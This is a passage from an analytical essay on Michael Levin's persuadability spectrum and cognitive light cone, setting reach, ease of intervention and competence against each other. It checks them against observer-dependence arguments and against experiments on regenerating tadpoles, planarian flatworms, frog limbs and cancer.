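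A system is even harder to place when several methods work on it. A doctor who wants a man to stop drinking could prescribe a drug that makes alcohol sickening, arrange payments for sober weeks, or show him the evidence about his liver. If the payments work best, the rule places him with the dog in this respect, although he fully understands what the doctor says.

Levin Lab also defines a system's level of cognition as the highest level that it is helpful to attribute to the system when predicting, controlling or communicating with it. This definition avoids the result above because the man stays at the right-hand end as long as reasoning with him helps. The lab treats this as equivalent to the level of the most efficient model, but the two definitions give different levels whenever a cruder method works better.

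The two definitions also give different results when technology improves. If engineers invented an implant that made steering a pigeon's neurons easier than training it, the efficiency rule would move every pigeon towards the clock end of the spectrum, although the pigeons had not changed. Under the other definition they would stay where they were, since training would still help. That definition is therefore better for measuring agency, but it needs a threshold for "helpful". Otherwise, a trivial benefit from talking to a system would place it at the far right.

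*Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* describes how bioethicists usually divide influence on people into three kinds. Rational persuasion works through the merit of reasons, coercion removes choice, and manipulation covers everything in between. Some of these have no obvious place on the persuadability spectrum. A threat, for example, requires the listener to understand language and foresee consequences, but it changes behaviour through the prospect of punishment.

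When words change someone's behaviour, the cause may be something other than the argument. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* describes two prominent models of persuasion that distinguish effortful thinking about a message from the use of shortcuts. In one model these are alternative routes, and in the other they can operate together. A patient might accept medical advice because it is well supported, because the speaker wears a white coat, or for both reasons. To test whether the quality of the reasons matters, an experimenter could give some listeners good reasons and others bad ones, while keeping the speaker and the length of the message the same. If both groups changed equally, the quality of the reasons made no difference. Experiments on language models, which also respond to arguments, need the same control.

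Failure to persuade is ambiguous too, because a person can understand an argument perfectly and still reject it. The speaker then gains no control, even though the listener has the capacity that the right-hand end of the spectrum is supposed to mark. Levin Lab acknowledges that the aim changes at this end, from prediction and control to a relationship in which each side may change the other's mind. This describes argument better, but the ratio does not measure it, since a conversation in which the listener persuaded the speaker would count as a failure.

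### Dependence on the observer

Levin and Resnik accept a dependence on the observer, which applies to control as well as detection because an observer may lack the skill to choose the right tools. A shepherd can send a sheepdog around a flock with a whistle, while a tourist with the same dog can only pull its lead, so the tourist's evidence places the dog much further left on the spectrum. Levin Lab makes the stronger claim that a level of cognition is a property of the interactions an observer can have with a system, and compares estimating another system's intelligence to taking an IQ test oneself.

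Calling these judgements fallible is in some tension with calling them "not objective", as Levin and Resnik do. If the tourist is mistaken, he has missed a fact about the dog, but he may be right about the dog's place on the spectrum for him if it has a separate place for each observer. The two claims are compatible if a placement is relative to a stated set of tools and skills. The tourist could still be wrong about which of his own tools would work best, for instance if he had biscuits in his pocket and didn't think to use them.

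In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that the dependence goes beyond differences in skill. They adopt four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work, and claim that an observer must make a choice before applying each one. Together, these choices make up a "reference frame".

- An agent has a boundary. If a person is using a stick, an observer can count the stick as part of the agent or as part of the surroundings.
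- An agent is the source of its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. In a formal causal model, however, the answer can depend on which variables the modeller includes.
- An agent has a goal. The difficulty is that an observer can describe any system with outputs as pursuing one. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour at all, because no action is then better than another.
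- An agent adapts its behaviour. Suppose a program always gives the same response to the same input. Its output changes with its input, so it is adaptive in one sense, but its rule never changes, so in another sense it is not.

Abel and colleagues make a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof and a mathematical definition of frames to future work. They treat agency as something a system either has or lacks, though they allow that others could develop a graded version. Their examples show convincingly that an observer has to make choices. They also call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim, because some may be better than others.

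An observer who only watches cannot distinguish the broken thermostat from a working one set to 20, but if the observer turns the dial to 22, only the working one responds. Abel and colleagues themselves note that behaviour leaves rewards undetermined "without intervention", and Levin's spectrum is about interventions. Following Dennett, they also mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing a frame, which is close to Levin's rule. Whether a frame's usefulness shows that a system really has goals is a separate dispute.

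Even when we test a system by intervening on it, we still have to choose where its boundary lies. If a tenant pleads with her thermostat and a housemate overhears and turns the dial, the plea has worked on the house, including the housemate, but the thermostat alone is no more persuadable than before.

### Precise measures that are still relative

A measure of agency can depend on the observer and still give exact answers. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent. The paper describes a "device" by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by what it tries to optimise. A falling stone is better described as a device, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is borderline, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the set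 point" are about equally simple. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to positions, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

Orseau and colleagues start by assuming that agents and devices are equally likely. Let A be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, and D its probability if the system is a device. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives:

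P(agent) = A / (A + D)

The test case is an object moving on a grid with four coloured balloons, any of which could be its goal. If the object is a device, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in the cell in front of it.

Suppose the object has moved ten steps across empty cells straight towards the red balloon, with the other three balloons directly behind it. The agent model allows any error rate from 0 to 100 per cent. Averaged over those rates, the probability of ten correct moves in a row is 1/11. Red is one of four equally likely goals, so A is about 1/4 × 1/11 = 1/44. The device model has to allow any mixture of the four possible moves on meeting an empty cell, which gives D = 6/(11 × 12 × 13) = 1/286. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore about 87 per cent.

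If the observer had not listed the red balloon as a possible goal, every step would lead away from the remaining goals. The same formulas would then give a probability of about 0.04 per cent, even though the object and its path are the same. Anyone who uses the same list will get the same answer, but the answer depends heavily on the list.

The result also depends on the starting weights. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent in a version that penalises devices for the computing time they need. They suggest compensating by reducing the weight of an agent whose goal takes L bits to describe from 2^−L to 2^−2L. For a 10-bit goal, this reduces the weight from about one in a thousand to about one in a million, and the adjustment isn't based on anything in the system's behaviour. The method also covers only part of Levin's rule, because it measures how well each description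 predicts behaviour but not the effort of controlling that behaviour.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing whether a system's physical dynamics are consistent with its being a rational agent with particular beliefs and goals, rather than comparing predictions. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can observe only part of its situation.) This definition doesn't depend on the observer's effort, but the observer still has to choose whether and how to interpret the system as an agent. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), part of the same line of research, a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and adopting any of these interpretations is optional.

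A measurement can be useful even if it depends on a frame. Anyone who knows a train's speed can convert a passenger's walking speed relative to the seats into a speed relative to the track, but there is no comparable way to convert the tourist's estimate of the sheepdog into the shepherd's. Persuadability is more like the difficulty of opening a safe. That difficulty depends on who is trying, so testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a specified set of tools.

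An experimenter could report a system's place on the spectrum in the same way, by specifying the tools, the hours allowed and the behaviours to be changed. Other laboratories could then repeat the test and compare systems under the same conditions. Levin's definitions include no such standard, so for now, if two laboratories place systems differently, the cause could be the systems or the experimenters.

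## Whether the two measures agree

A system's position on the persuadability spectrum might not match the size of its cognitive light cone, even if every laboratory agreed on that position. Some of Levin's wording supports merging the two measures, so that agency is the scale of a system's goals and interventions are the way to discover that scale. In the abstract of his 2019 paper, Levin links higher levels of agency to larger cognitive boundaries. In a box in the 2022 paper, he writes that the range of states that can stress an agent "in effect, defines their degree of cognitive capacity". A cell stressed by the sugar level around it, an animal stressed by a rival on its territory and a person stressed by global inequality would then form a single ranking.

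The rest of the 2022 paper is hard to reconcile with this. Levin writes there that the degree of cognition is "not a single parameter" but shorthand for the shape and size of a system's capacities in a space of many dimensions. In a talk on the podcast Thoughtforms Life, he compares minds "with respect to a particular component", the scale of their goals, which implies that minds have other components. In *chat with Carlos E Perez about the TAME framework*, Levin wants to know what kinds of problem a system can solve, how big its light cone is, and in what space it pursues its goals, rather than whether it is intelligent.

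### Reach, kind of intervention and competence

Levin's papers define three quantities: the size of a system's light cone (its reach), the kind of intervention that works best on it (its place on the persuadability spectrum), and its competence (which Levin calls intelligence).

In the 2022 paper, Levin tests competence separately, estimating a system's intelligence by how well it avoids getting stuck at a local maximum, a position that is better than all its neighbours but not the best available. His example is a dog separated from its goal by a fence. Suppose the goal is food one metre away, and the nearest gap is ten metres along the fence. A dog that only ever moves closer to the food will stay pressed against the fence, because every step towards the gap takes it further away. To succeed, it has to let its distance from the food grow from one metre to about ten. Levin applies the same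 test to a group of cells, which moves through a range of possible body shapes instead of a field.

A dog could be very good at getting around fences and still not care about what happens next month. Reach and competence are unlikely to be completely independent, though, because a detour requires some foresight. Levin describes a person who locks the refrigerator at night and hides the keys from his "midnight self", who has a shorter cognitive boundary and less patience, so reach and competence both decrease in this example.

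Chis-Ciure and Levin recently defined the cone as the scale of the goal state that a system can reliably achieve despite obstacles. This definition combines the two measures, because a system that keeps failing has a smaller cone. Levin and Resnik also count goals that an agent never reaches, such as a spontaneously aborted embryo's goal of forming a child. Their definition keeps the scale of a system's goals separate from its competence at reaching them, so it is better for testing whether the two measures agree.

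### Whether persuadability corresponds to intelligence

Levin and Resnik write that the spectrum of persuadability corresponds to the spectrum of intelligence. They reason that there is little point in using language on an agent that cannot understand it, but that language may be preferable to brute force for an agent that can. This reasoning sets an upper limit, since a system can be no further right on the persuadability spectrum than its understanding allows. It does not show that a system with great understanding will be near that limit.

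The correspondence between intelligence and persuadability also holds partly by definition. The proposed characteristics of intelligence include plasticity, which includes being open to a change of goal, and learning from experience, which animal trainers rely on. Language includes being persuadable by words, and reasoning includes being persuadable by abstract arguments. Any system with these characteristics is therefore persuadable. But intelligence in William James's sense means reaching a goal by varied means, which doesn't require that anyone else can change the goal, so its correspondence with persuadability needs evidence.

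One reason to expect the two measures to agree somewhat is that a competent system finds its own means to a new goal. A passenger can redirect a taxi by giving the driver a new address, whereas a toy train goes only where someone has laid track. Competence therefore reduces the work that remains once the goal has changed. But it does not make the goal easier to change, and may make it harder, since a driver determined to reach the first address could use his knowledge of the streets to evade anyone who tried to stop him. The list of characteristics contains the same tension between persistence, which keeps an agent to its goal, and plasticity, which partly means being ready to exchange that goal for another.

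An experiment could show how strong the relation is. One team would score many systems on how they handle detours and obstacles, a second team would look for the easiest way to change each system's behaviour, and a statistician would compare the two rankings. Levin and Resnik support the correspondence with an argument and examples rather than such a comparison.

### Four cases

The two measures agree about a mechanical clock built to run for 10,000 years. The clock pursues no goal, so its light cone has zero reach, and only work on the hardware will change what it does. The case mainly shows that a long lifespan does not imply a long reach, though the clock's builders may well have an enormous light cone. If they added a device that corrected the clock by the noon Sun, the clock would have a set point and an error to reduce. Its reach would be only about a day, because the error would concern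 only the latest noon.

A chess engine can search many moves ahead and beat any human player, but it plans for nothing beyond the game, such as keeping its power on or entering the next tournament. Measured in metres and hours, its cone is about as large as that of a person cooking dinner. Argument can't change its moves, but a programmer can change its style of play by altering the values it assigns to the pieces, much like turning a dial. Although the engine is far better at chess than a dog is at anything, it is therefore near the thermostat on the persuadability spectrum.

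This is a problem for the claim that persuadability corresponds to intelligence. A defender could reply that the engine isn't very intelligent, because Levin counts the ability to generalise as an important aspect of intelligence and the engine can only play chess. This reply is fair, but it requires a separate score for breadth, which makes a single measure harder to defend.

Suppose next that a fanatic wants to convert the whole world, plans decades ahead and ignores every argument against his aim. His goals reach as far as almost anyone's, yet the only effective way to stop him may be to lock him up. He will still take another road if someone explains that a bridge is closed, so argument works on his choice of means but not on his ultimate aim. We also cannot infer the scale of that aim from the method that works best on it, since a locked door would also stop a burglar who only wanted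 a television.

The reverse case is a person who changes her mind whenever she hears a good argument, but who cares only about today. She is at the far right of the spectrum and has a reach of one day. She is a weaker example than the fanatic, because the cone covers the largest goals that a system *can* pursue. If a friend could persuade her to start saving for her old age, her potential reach was large all along. Being open to argument may be one way for reach to grow, which would connect the two measures. A stronger example is someone with severe memory loss, who might follow an argument perfectly and act on it at once, but be unable to keep a plan in mind until the next day.

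| Case | Reach of goals | Intervention that works best | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock built to last 10,000 years | None | Altering the mechanism | None |
| Chess engine | One game | Changing its settings | Very high at chess, none elsewhere |
| Fanatic | The world, for decades | Force against his aim, argument about his means | Ordinary or high |
| Person who cares only about today | One day | Argument | Ordinary |

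The fanatic ranks highest by reach, the person who cares only about today ranks highest by intervention, and the chess engine ranks highest by competence if the test is chess. These cases are invented, so they show that the three quantities can rank agents differently, but not how often they do. In existing animals, the rankings may agree fairly well.

### A formula for competence

Chis-Ciure and Levin propose a number for competence, which they call search efficiency. They first describe a task as a problem space with five parts:

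- the states that the system could be in, including the goal
- the operators, which are the moves that take it from one state to another
- the constraints, which rule out some moves
- an evaluation of how good each state is
- a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead that the system looks.

They then compare the system with a blind searcher that makes random moves in the same problem space:

K = log₁₀(average cost of the blind search / average cost to the system)

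K compares the time or energy a system uses to reach a goal with what it would take by chance. A system that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra point means that the system needs a tenth as much time or energy. A system with a K of 3, for example, needs a thousandth of what it would take by chance.

Chis-Ciure and Levin's simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards the source of a chemical signal. The cell has to travel 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length. Without a signal it wanders at random, and its measured rate of spreading is 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. They estimate the time for a blind search by dividing the square of the distance by this rate, which gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. A cell that follows the signal takes about 100 seconds, so it is 150 to 200 times faster, and K is between 2.18 and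 2.30. They acknowledge that another common formula for random walks would halve the blind time, but this would lower K only to between 1.88 and 2.00.

They also claim that K automatically corrects for the difficulty of the task, because a larger problem takes more effort for both the blind searcher and the system. In their own example, however, the effort grows faster for the blind searcher. If the distance were ten times longer, the blind search would take a hundred times as long, but an amoeba crawling at the same speed would take only ten times as long. Assuming the amoeba could still detect the signal, its K would rise by 1 even though it had become no better at navigating. K therefore reflects both competence and reach, because the same ability gets a higher score when the goal is further away.

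The effect is stronger in problems where possibilities multiply. For flatworms that grow new heads adapted to a toxic barium solution, Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate a K of about 21. They assume that the worm's cells have to find the right combination of ten genes among 2,700. If five genes were enough, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. A chess engine's K would vary just as much. Suppose a position has a forced win in five moves, and only one of the 30 legal moves is correct each time. A player guessing at random would need an average of 30⁵, or 24 million, attempts. If the engine succeeded on its first attempt, its K, calculated by counting attempts, would be 7.4. For a similar win in 15 moves it would be 22, so the engine would rank above the worm only on the longer puzzle.

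Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that a K value holds only for a stated problem space, and they consider it a virtue of the measure that researchers must state their assumptions to use it. That makes K useful for comparing two systems on the same problem. It gives much weaker support for putting an amoeba, a flatworm and a vertebrate's brain on one axis, which Chis-Ciure and Levin also hope to do.

The flatworm example shows that the horizon in the problem space measures something different from the light cone. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate the worm's horizon at about six hours, based on one phase in the division of its stem cells, and they call such estimates educated guesses. The worm takes 37 days to complete its adapted head. If both figures are right, it reaches a goal almost 150 times further ahead than its horizon. Neither K nor the horizon indicates a system's place on the persuadability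 spectrum, since an experimenter can calculate both without trying to change the system's goal.

### Okasha's four concepts of agency

Researchers who study agency in biology also disagree about what the word means. The philosopher Samir Okasha surveyed the subject in a 2018 book. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, describes the range of notions in it as running from goal-directedness to flexible behaviour to adaptedness. A post called *Concepts of agency in biology* summarises a shorter paper by Okasha from 2023, in which he distinguishes four concepts:

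- A minimal agent does things, rather than only having things happen to it. A rat that moves its paw towards a lever is behaving, but if a scientist moves the paw, the rat is not.
- An intelligent agent, as researchers in AI use the term, senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response. A thermostat qualifies.
- A rational agent, in the economist's sense, makes consistent choices, as if it were maximising some quantity. If it prefers seeds to berries and berries to leaves, it also prefers seeds to leaves.
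- An intentional agent acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions.

Okasha puts the minimal agent at one end of a continuum and the intentional agent at the other. The intelligent agent and the rational agent, which fall between them, are harder to order, because an animal could respond flexibly to its environment and still make inconsistent choices. Okasha's four concepts match Levin's quantities only partly. An intelligent agent's flexibility resembles competence, and an argument works on an intentional agent by changing its beliefs and intentions. But none of the four concepts depends on how distant an agent's goals are, and Levin has no measure of consistency of choice.

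Okasha says the choice of concept depends on the researcher's purpose. Some biologists and philosophers want to identify what is distinctive about organisms. The concept of an intelligent agent comes closest to what they mean, although it also covers cells and the immune system, so it doesn't single organisms out. Others find it useful to explain evolved behaviour as if the organism were reasoning its way to a goal. The concept of a rational or intentional agent suits them better, and they can treat a plant as an agent without believing it has desires.

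Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, argue that the degree of agency depends on the number and depth of the hierarchical structures inside the agent. Applying their measure requires examining how a system is built, whereas Levin's three quantities concern what the system does and how it responds. Two systems that behave identically could therefore score differently on Babcock and McShea's measure.

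A reader commenting on *Concepts of agency in biology* suggests finding clearly specified, measurable properties first and building concepts from them. Levin's quantities suit this approach if experimenters report them separately, as a profile, and state which problems and behaviours they tested. Profiles don't give a single ranking of all systems, but they allow some comparisons. An adult human has a greater reach than a bacterium and responds to arguments as well as to cruder interventions. The adult's lead in competence depends on the problems chosen. Levin tells Perez that bacteria do very well in some problem spaces where people don't usually solve problems. On problems that both face, such as finding food beyond a barrier, the adult is ahead on all three quantities, and so ranks higher however one weights them.

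Whether the fanatic ranks above the person who cares only about today depends on the weight given to each measure, and Levin's papers don't provide any weights. A police force assessing the danger from the fanatic would give most weight to his reach and competence, while a mediator would first want to know whether he listens to arguments.

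## What the experiments on living tissue show

Levin's evidence for applying either measure to groups of cells comes mostly from frogs and flatworms. Tissue can't be persuaded by argument, so these experiments test a position further left on the persuadability spectrum, near the thermostat. They test whether tissue has a set point for the shape of the body, and whether an experimenter can change it without rebuilding the tissue cell by cell. Such a set point would also matter for Levin's light cone, because a goal such as the length of a limb would belong to the group of cells.

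Many of the experiments change cells' voltages. Every living cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane by moving charged atoms through pumps and channels, and the inside is usually negative. A cell depolarises when its inside becomes less negative and hyperpolarises when it becomes more negative. Gap junctions let charged atoms pass between neighbouring cells, which brings the cells' voltages closer together. Suppose two similar cells would rest at −70 and −20 millivolts when separate. If the junctions between them conduct twice as well as either cell's membrane, they settle at −50 and −40, and the difference shrinks from 50 millivolts to 10. Levin calls the slow exchange of these voltage signals developmental bioelectricity. Changes in voltage affect which genes a cell uses, and therefore what it builds.

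### Tadpole faces that correct themselves

Tadpoles of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* can recover from some severe facial defects. For *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole* (2012), Vandenberg, Adams and Levin interfered with a pump that moves hydrogen ions in frog embryos. This altered the cells' voltage and acidity and caused a wide range of defects, some of which disappeared before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs. Levin says the eyes and jaws move along unnatural paths and stop only when they form a correct frog face.

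Another laboratory has repeated the finding, although it belongs to the same university and research centre as Levin's. In *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019), Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues produced defects by exposing embryos to alcohol, the drug thioridazine or a drug called ICI 118,551, or by injecting a molecule that hinders cartilage formation. They then measured the tadpoles' faces at stage 45, an early stage of development, and again at stage 49. They measured 120 untreated tadpoles and between 60 and 76 in each of three treated groups.

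Thioridazine gave the clearest result. At stage 45, the angle between the nostrils and the midline of the head differed from normal by more than 10 degrees on average, and by stage 49 it differed by less than 3. The corners of the mouth started out of place and ended statistically indistinguishable from those of untreated tadpoles. Pinet and colleagues also stained the cartilage of tadpoles from every group and scored its shape:

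| Treatment | Defect counted | Stage 45 | Stage 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Severe | Over 60% | 13% |
| Alcohol | Severe | 24% | 12% |
| Injection against cartilage | Any noticeable | About 80% | 43% |
| ICI 118,551 | Severe | 90–98% | 90–98% |

Staining requires dead specimens, so the cartilage scores at the two stages come from different tadpoles. A group could therefore appear to improve because its worst-affected members had died. Such deaths are unlikely to explain the whole result, because Pinet and colleagues also followed individual tadpoles in the thioridazine group, and most of those with misshapen eyes matched untreated tadpoles by stage 50.

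The correction had limits. A tadpole with two misshapen eyes could greatly improve the shape of one but not the other. In the group whose injections targeted cartilage, the right corner of the mouth moved closer to its normal position while the left corner moved further away. Cartilage that was missing after treatment with ICI 118,551 never appeared, so Pinet and colleagues concluded that tadpoles at this age can reshape existing parts but cannot make new ones.

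Defects can also persist for reasons other than missing parts. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin, 2025), from the same laboratory as Pinet, compared defects caused by thioridazine with those caused by ivermectin, a drug against parasitic worms. Most of the thioridazine defects faded, while the ivermectin defects persisted or worsened. In the ivermectin group, the eyes were normally shaped at stage 45 but abnormally shaped at stage 49, and one part of the lower jaw got worse in every tadpole. These measurements come from a single round of the experiment, with 24 to 30 tadpoles in each group.

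Feedback could explain the ivermectin result in two ways. The drug may have damaged the machinery that corrects faces, as cutting the wire to a heater disables a thermostat. Or it may have changed the set point, so that the tissue now corrects towards a different face. An experimenter could distinguish these by disturbing the abnormal face again, since tissue with a new set point would return to the same abnormal shape. Jones and colleagues did not run this test, but their tadpoles' steady deterioration looks more like damage than a new set point.

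Voltage does not explain the difference between the drugs in any simple way. Jones and colleagues describe ivermectin-treated animals as depolarised, but the treatment used by Vandenberg and colleagues also altered voltage, and some of the defects it caused disappeared. Nerves may play a part, since the ivermectin tadpoles had too few in the head and the thioridazine tadpoles had too many. Jones and colleagues also found that the genes for the hormone prolactin and for enzymes that break down tissue were more active in the tadpoles that recovered.

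In control theory, the enzymes would be called effectors, like the heater. Nobody yet knows how a tadpole detects that its face is wrong, so the comparator and the place where a set point might be stored have not been identified. In some places the muscles of the thioridazine tadpoles recovered although the cartilage beneath them did not. This suggests that different tissues correct themselves separately, which makes a single stored plan of the face less likely.

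### Flatworms that keep growing two heads

The flatworm experiments come closer to showing a set point because the experimenters changed what the tissue rebuilds. Each piece of a cut-up planarian flatworm normally grows into a complete worm with one head and one tail. Oviedo and colleagues (2010) briefly exposed fragments to octanol, a chemical that closes gap junctions, and some of them grew a head at each end. When the researchers cut off these heads in plain water, long after the drug had gone, the middle pieces again grew two heads. The treatment had not altered the worms' DNA.

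In experiments by Durant and colleagues (2017), about a quarter of the treated worms grew two heads and most of the others looked normal. When the researchers cut the normal-looking worms again in plain water, about a quarter of those also grew two heads. A worm's current shape therefore could not be used to predict what it would build after the next injury. Levin and Resnik describe this as a "bioelectrical pattern memory" of what to build after a future injury. Similarly, turning a thermostat's dial while the heating is off changes the room's later temperature but not its current one.

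Only a quarter of the worms showed this result, which weakens the thermostat analogy. A thermostat set to 22 degrees heats the room to 22 every time, whereas the treatment seems to have left these worms in a state from which either result could follow.

This experiment also gives a rough size for the tissue's light cone. If one end of a fragment is becoming a head, the wound at the other end has to become a tail, so cells at each wound need information from the other end. Closing the gap junctions cuts off one route for that information, and each wound may then grow a head regardless of what is happening at the other. If this explanation is right, the cells' shared goal normally extends over the length of the fragment, which is many times the length of a cell, and over the days the fragment needs to regrow its missing parts.

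### Eyes and legs from brief or simple treatments

In the frog embryo, the cells that will become eyes have a distinctive voltage. Pai and colleagues (2012) added ion channels to cells elsewhere in the embryo to change their voltage, and eyes formed in places such as the gut and the tail. The experimenters did not specify how to make a lens or a retina, or how to arrange them.

Adult frogs normally grow only a spike of cartilage after losing a leg. Murugan and colleagues (2022) covered the stumps of some adult frogs for 24 hours with a cap containing five drugs in a silk gel. Other frogs received the cap without the drugs or no treatment. Over the next 18 months, the frogs given the drugs grew much more complete legs than the others, with bone, nerves and the beginnings of toes. They could swim with these legs, although the legs were not full copies of the originals.

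The drugs in the leg experiment reduced inflammation and scarring and helped nerves, blood vessels and muscle grow. They were not intended to reprogram the tissue by changing its voltage, though people sometimes describe them that way. The experiment therefore supports Levin's general claim that tissue can do most of the rebuilding itself, rather than any particular claim about bioelectric memory.

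Levin and Resnik cite both the eye and the leg experiments to support their ratio of control to effort. They write that a conventional approach might require careful control of many cells or genes, whereas a "very low information content trigger" achieved the same results. The leg treatment greatly reduced the time spent intervening, since it lasted one day out of about 550. It did less to reduce the knowledge needed, because choosing five drugs and a way to deliver them required a good understanding of how wounds heal.

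Levin's own laboratory and its collaborators produced the results on octanol-treated worms, eyes and legs, so repetition by unconnected groups would strengthen them considerably.

### Cancer as a shrinking light cone

Levin uses the light cone to explain cancer. A healthy cell helps maintain an organ much larger than itself, a task that can last up to a hundred years and often far outlasts the cell. If the cell's gap junctions close, it can no longer detect distant events or communicate with distant cells. It then behaves as its single-celled ancestors did, multiplying, moving to wherever conditions are best, and treating the rest of the body as its environment. Its cone shrinks in space from the body to one cell. It also shrinks in time, from decades to perhaps a year, because the tumour may kill the body it depends on.

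Cones of intermediate size are also possible on this view. A teratoma is a tumour that can contain teeth, hair, skin and muscle but never forms a working embryo. Levin places its organisation between that of single cells and that of whole organs. Some biologists regard even an ordinary tumour as an organ, which can take over other types of cell. If they are right, the tumour's cells still share a goal, and their cone has shrunk to the size of the tumour rather than to that of a single cell.

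Based on this account, Levin predicts that disrupting communication between cells can cause cancer even if their genes are undamaged, and that restoring communication can suppress it even if the genes are harmful. He also predicts that events far away in the body affect whether a tumour forms.

He reports that experiments on tadpoles support both halves of the first prediction. When researchers in his laboratory depolarised a particular population of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, the pigment cells became invasive and spread as cancer cells do. In other tadpoles, the researchers added human genes that normally cause tumours, and prevented the tumours by hyperpolarising cells. They controlled the voltage with light in some of these experiments. Chernet and Levin (2014), whom Levin and Resnik cite, tested the second prediction and reported that the voltage of cells far from the harmful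 gene also affected tumours.

These results show that voltage matters to cancer in tadpoles and that its effects can travel. They are weaker evidence that the cells' goals shrank. In the pigment-cell experiments, all the pigment cells converted in some tadpoles and none did in others. Levin himself cites this as an example of cells deciding as a single unit. Cells that convert together are presumably still receiving a common signal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cancer begins when a cell stops communicating with the others. A harmful signal passing through a working network would explain the result at least as well.

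A sharper test would separate the effects of voltage from those of communication between cells. An experimenter could close the gap junctions of some cells while holding their voltage steady, and change the voltage of others while leaving their junctions open. If Levin's account is right, the isolated cells should be more likely to become cancerous.

The idea that a cell's surroundings can restrain cancer is also older than the light cone. Researchers have known for decades that embryonic or regenerating tissue can return some cancer cells to normal growth. Levin's account does suggest a different emphasis in treatment. Chemotherapy tries to destroy cancer cells, and he asks whether doctors could instead reconnect them to the collective.

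### A simulation of goals growing from cell to tissue

If cognitive light cones shrink in cancer, they should grow during development, and a simulation can show whether such growth is possible in principle. *The scaling of goals from cellular to anatomical homeostasis* (Pio-Lopez et al., 2023) simulates a tissue as a flat grid of cells. Each cell has a small neural network and regulates its own metabolism, but no single cell contains a representation of the tissue's shape.

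The researchers evolved populations of these tissues to solve the French flag problem, a standard puzzle in developmental biology. The cells start out alike and have to form three stripes in the right order, like the flag's blue, white and red. Each cell can sense only itself and its neighbours, so it has to use signals that pass through the tissue to become part of the correct stripe.

The tissues evolved to form the stripes, using stress signals that spread from cell to cell. They could also recover the pattern after a disturbance and keep it stable for a long time, although the researchers had not selected for either ability. Long after settling down, some tissues suddenly rearranged themselves. The researchers had not expected this, so they looked for it in regenerating flatworms and observed something very similar.

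The simulation shows that evolution can turn many small feedback loops into a tissue that restores a large pattern, even though no cell contains the plan. A tissue-level goal therefore does not require a central controller. The simulation does not show that real tissues evolved this way, because the researchers chose the flag as the target of selection, and its three stripes are much simpler than a face. The flatworm observation is more interesting because the effect first appeared unexpectedly in the simulation and might not have appeared in the animal. However, sudden rearrangement after a long quiet period also happens in systems without goals, such as a hillside that gives way in a landslide.

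### Triggers, marbles and set points

A high ratio of control to effort can't by itself show that a system pursues goals. Flipping a light switch takes little effort and can turn on a stadium's floodlights, but the switch has no goal of lighting the pitch and does nothing if a lamp fails.

The cells of a frog embryo already contain what they need to make eyes, so altering the voltage of a few of them may simply start a routine that would otherwise run only in the head. The intricacy of the resulting eye doesn't show that the voltage is more than a switch. Pressing two buttons on a jukebox also produces an entire song, because the song is already on the record.

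Levin and Resnik accept part of this. In response to the objection that they mistake complexity for intelligence, they write that only experiments that disturb a system can reveal its abilities. By that standard, the induced eyes are incomplete evidence. A suitable experiment would remove part of the tissue while an eye was forming in the gut and see whether the remaining cells still made a whole eye, which they would not do if they were only following a fixed sequence of steps.

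The tadpoles pass a test of this kind, since they corrected several sorts of facial defect. But a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push, without comparing its position to a stored value. Growth alone might also account for some of the improvement. If an eye is 0.1 mm out of place in a head 1 mm wide, the error is 10 per cent of the width. If the head grows to 3 mm and the eye is still 0.1 mm out of place, the error is about 3 per cent of the width, although nothing has moved the eye back. Growth does not explain the cartilage scores well, because they record changes in shape, and it would not explain why ivermectin defects get worse as the tadpole grows.

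Correction is stronger evidence of a goal when the system reaches the same end by different means. A marble can only roll downhill, so a small ridge can stop it. Levin describes developing kidney tubules, which normally have about ten cells around their circumference. If an experimenter makes the cells much larger, a single cell can bend around itself to form a tubule of the same diameter. In another example, a tail grafted onto a salamander's side slowly turns into something more like a limb.

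A purely mechanistic account can describe each of these cases as a series of causes. The cells of the tubule respond to chemical signals and to forces from their neighbours, and these responses happen to produce the same diameter whether the cells are large or small. This may well be true, but the constant diameter remains a coincidence until someone finds what holds it steady. Looking for that cause is already looking for something like a set point, even if it turns out to be a balance of forces rather than a stored value.

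The two-headed worms also show that the end state itself can change. The second head's persistence alone would not be enough to show this, because a light switch also stays where someone leaves it. But the worms rebuild the second head after losing it, whereas leaving the stadium's light switch on does not replace a lamp that someone has removed.

Here, too, there is a mechanistic account. In 2008, several laboratories produced two-headed flatworms without octanol by silencing the gene for beta-catenin, a protein that helps mark the tail end. A network of such chemical signals could have two stable states, one leading to a single head and the other to two, and a brief disturbance could switch it between them. The network's state would then determine how many heads the worm had after each regrowth. Octanol would be one way to cause the switch, and voltage would be one step in the process.

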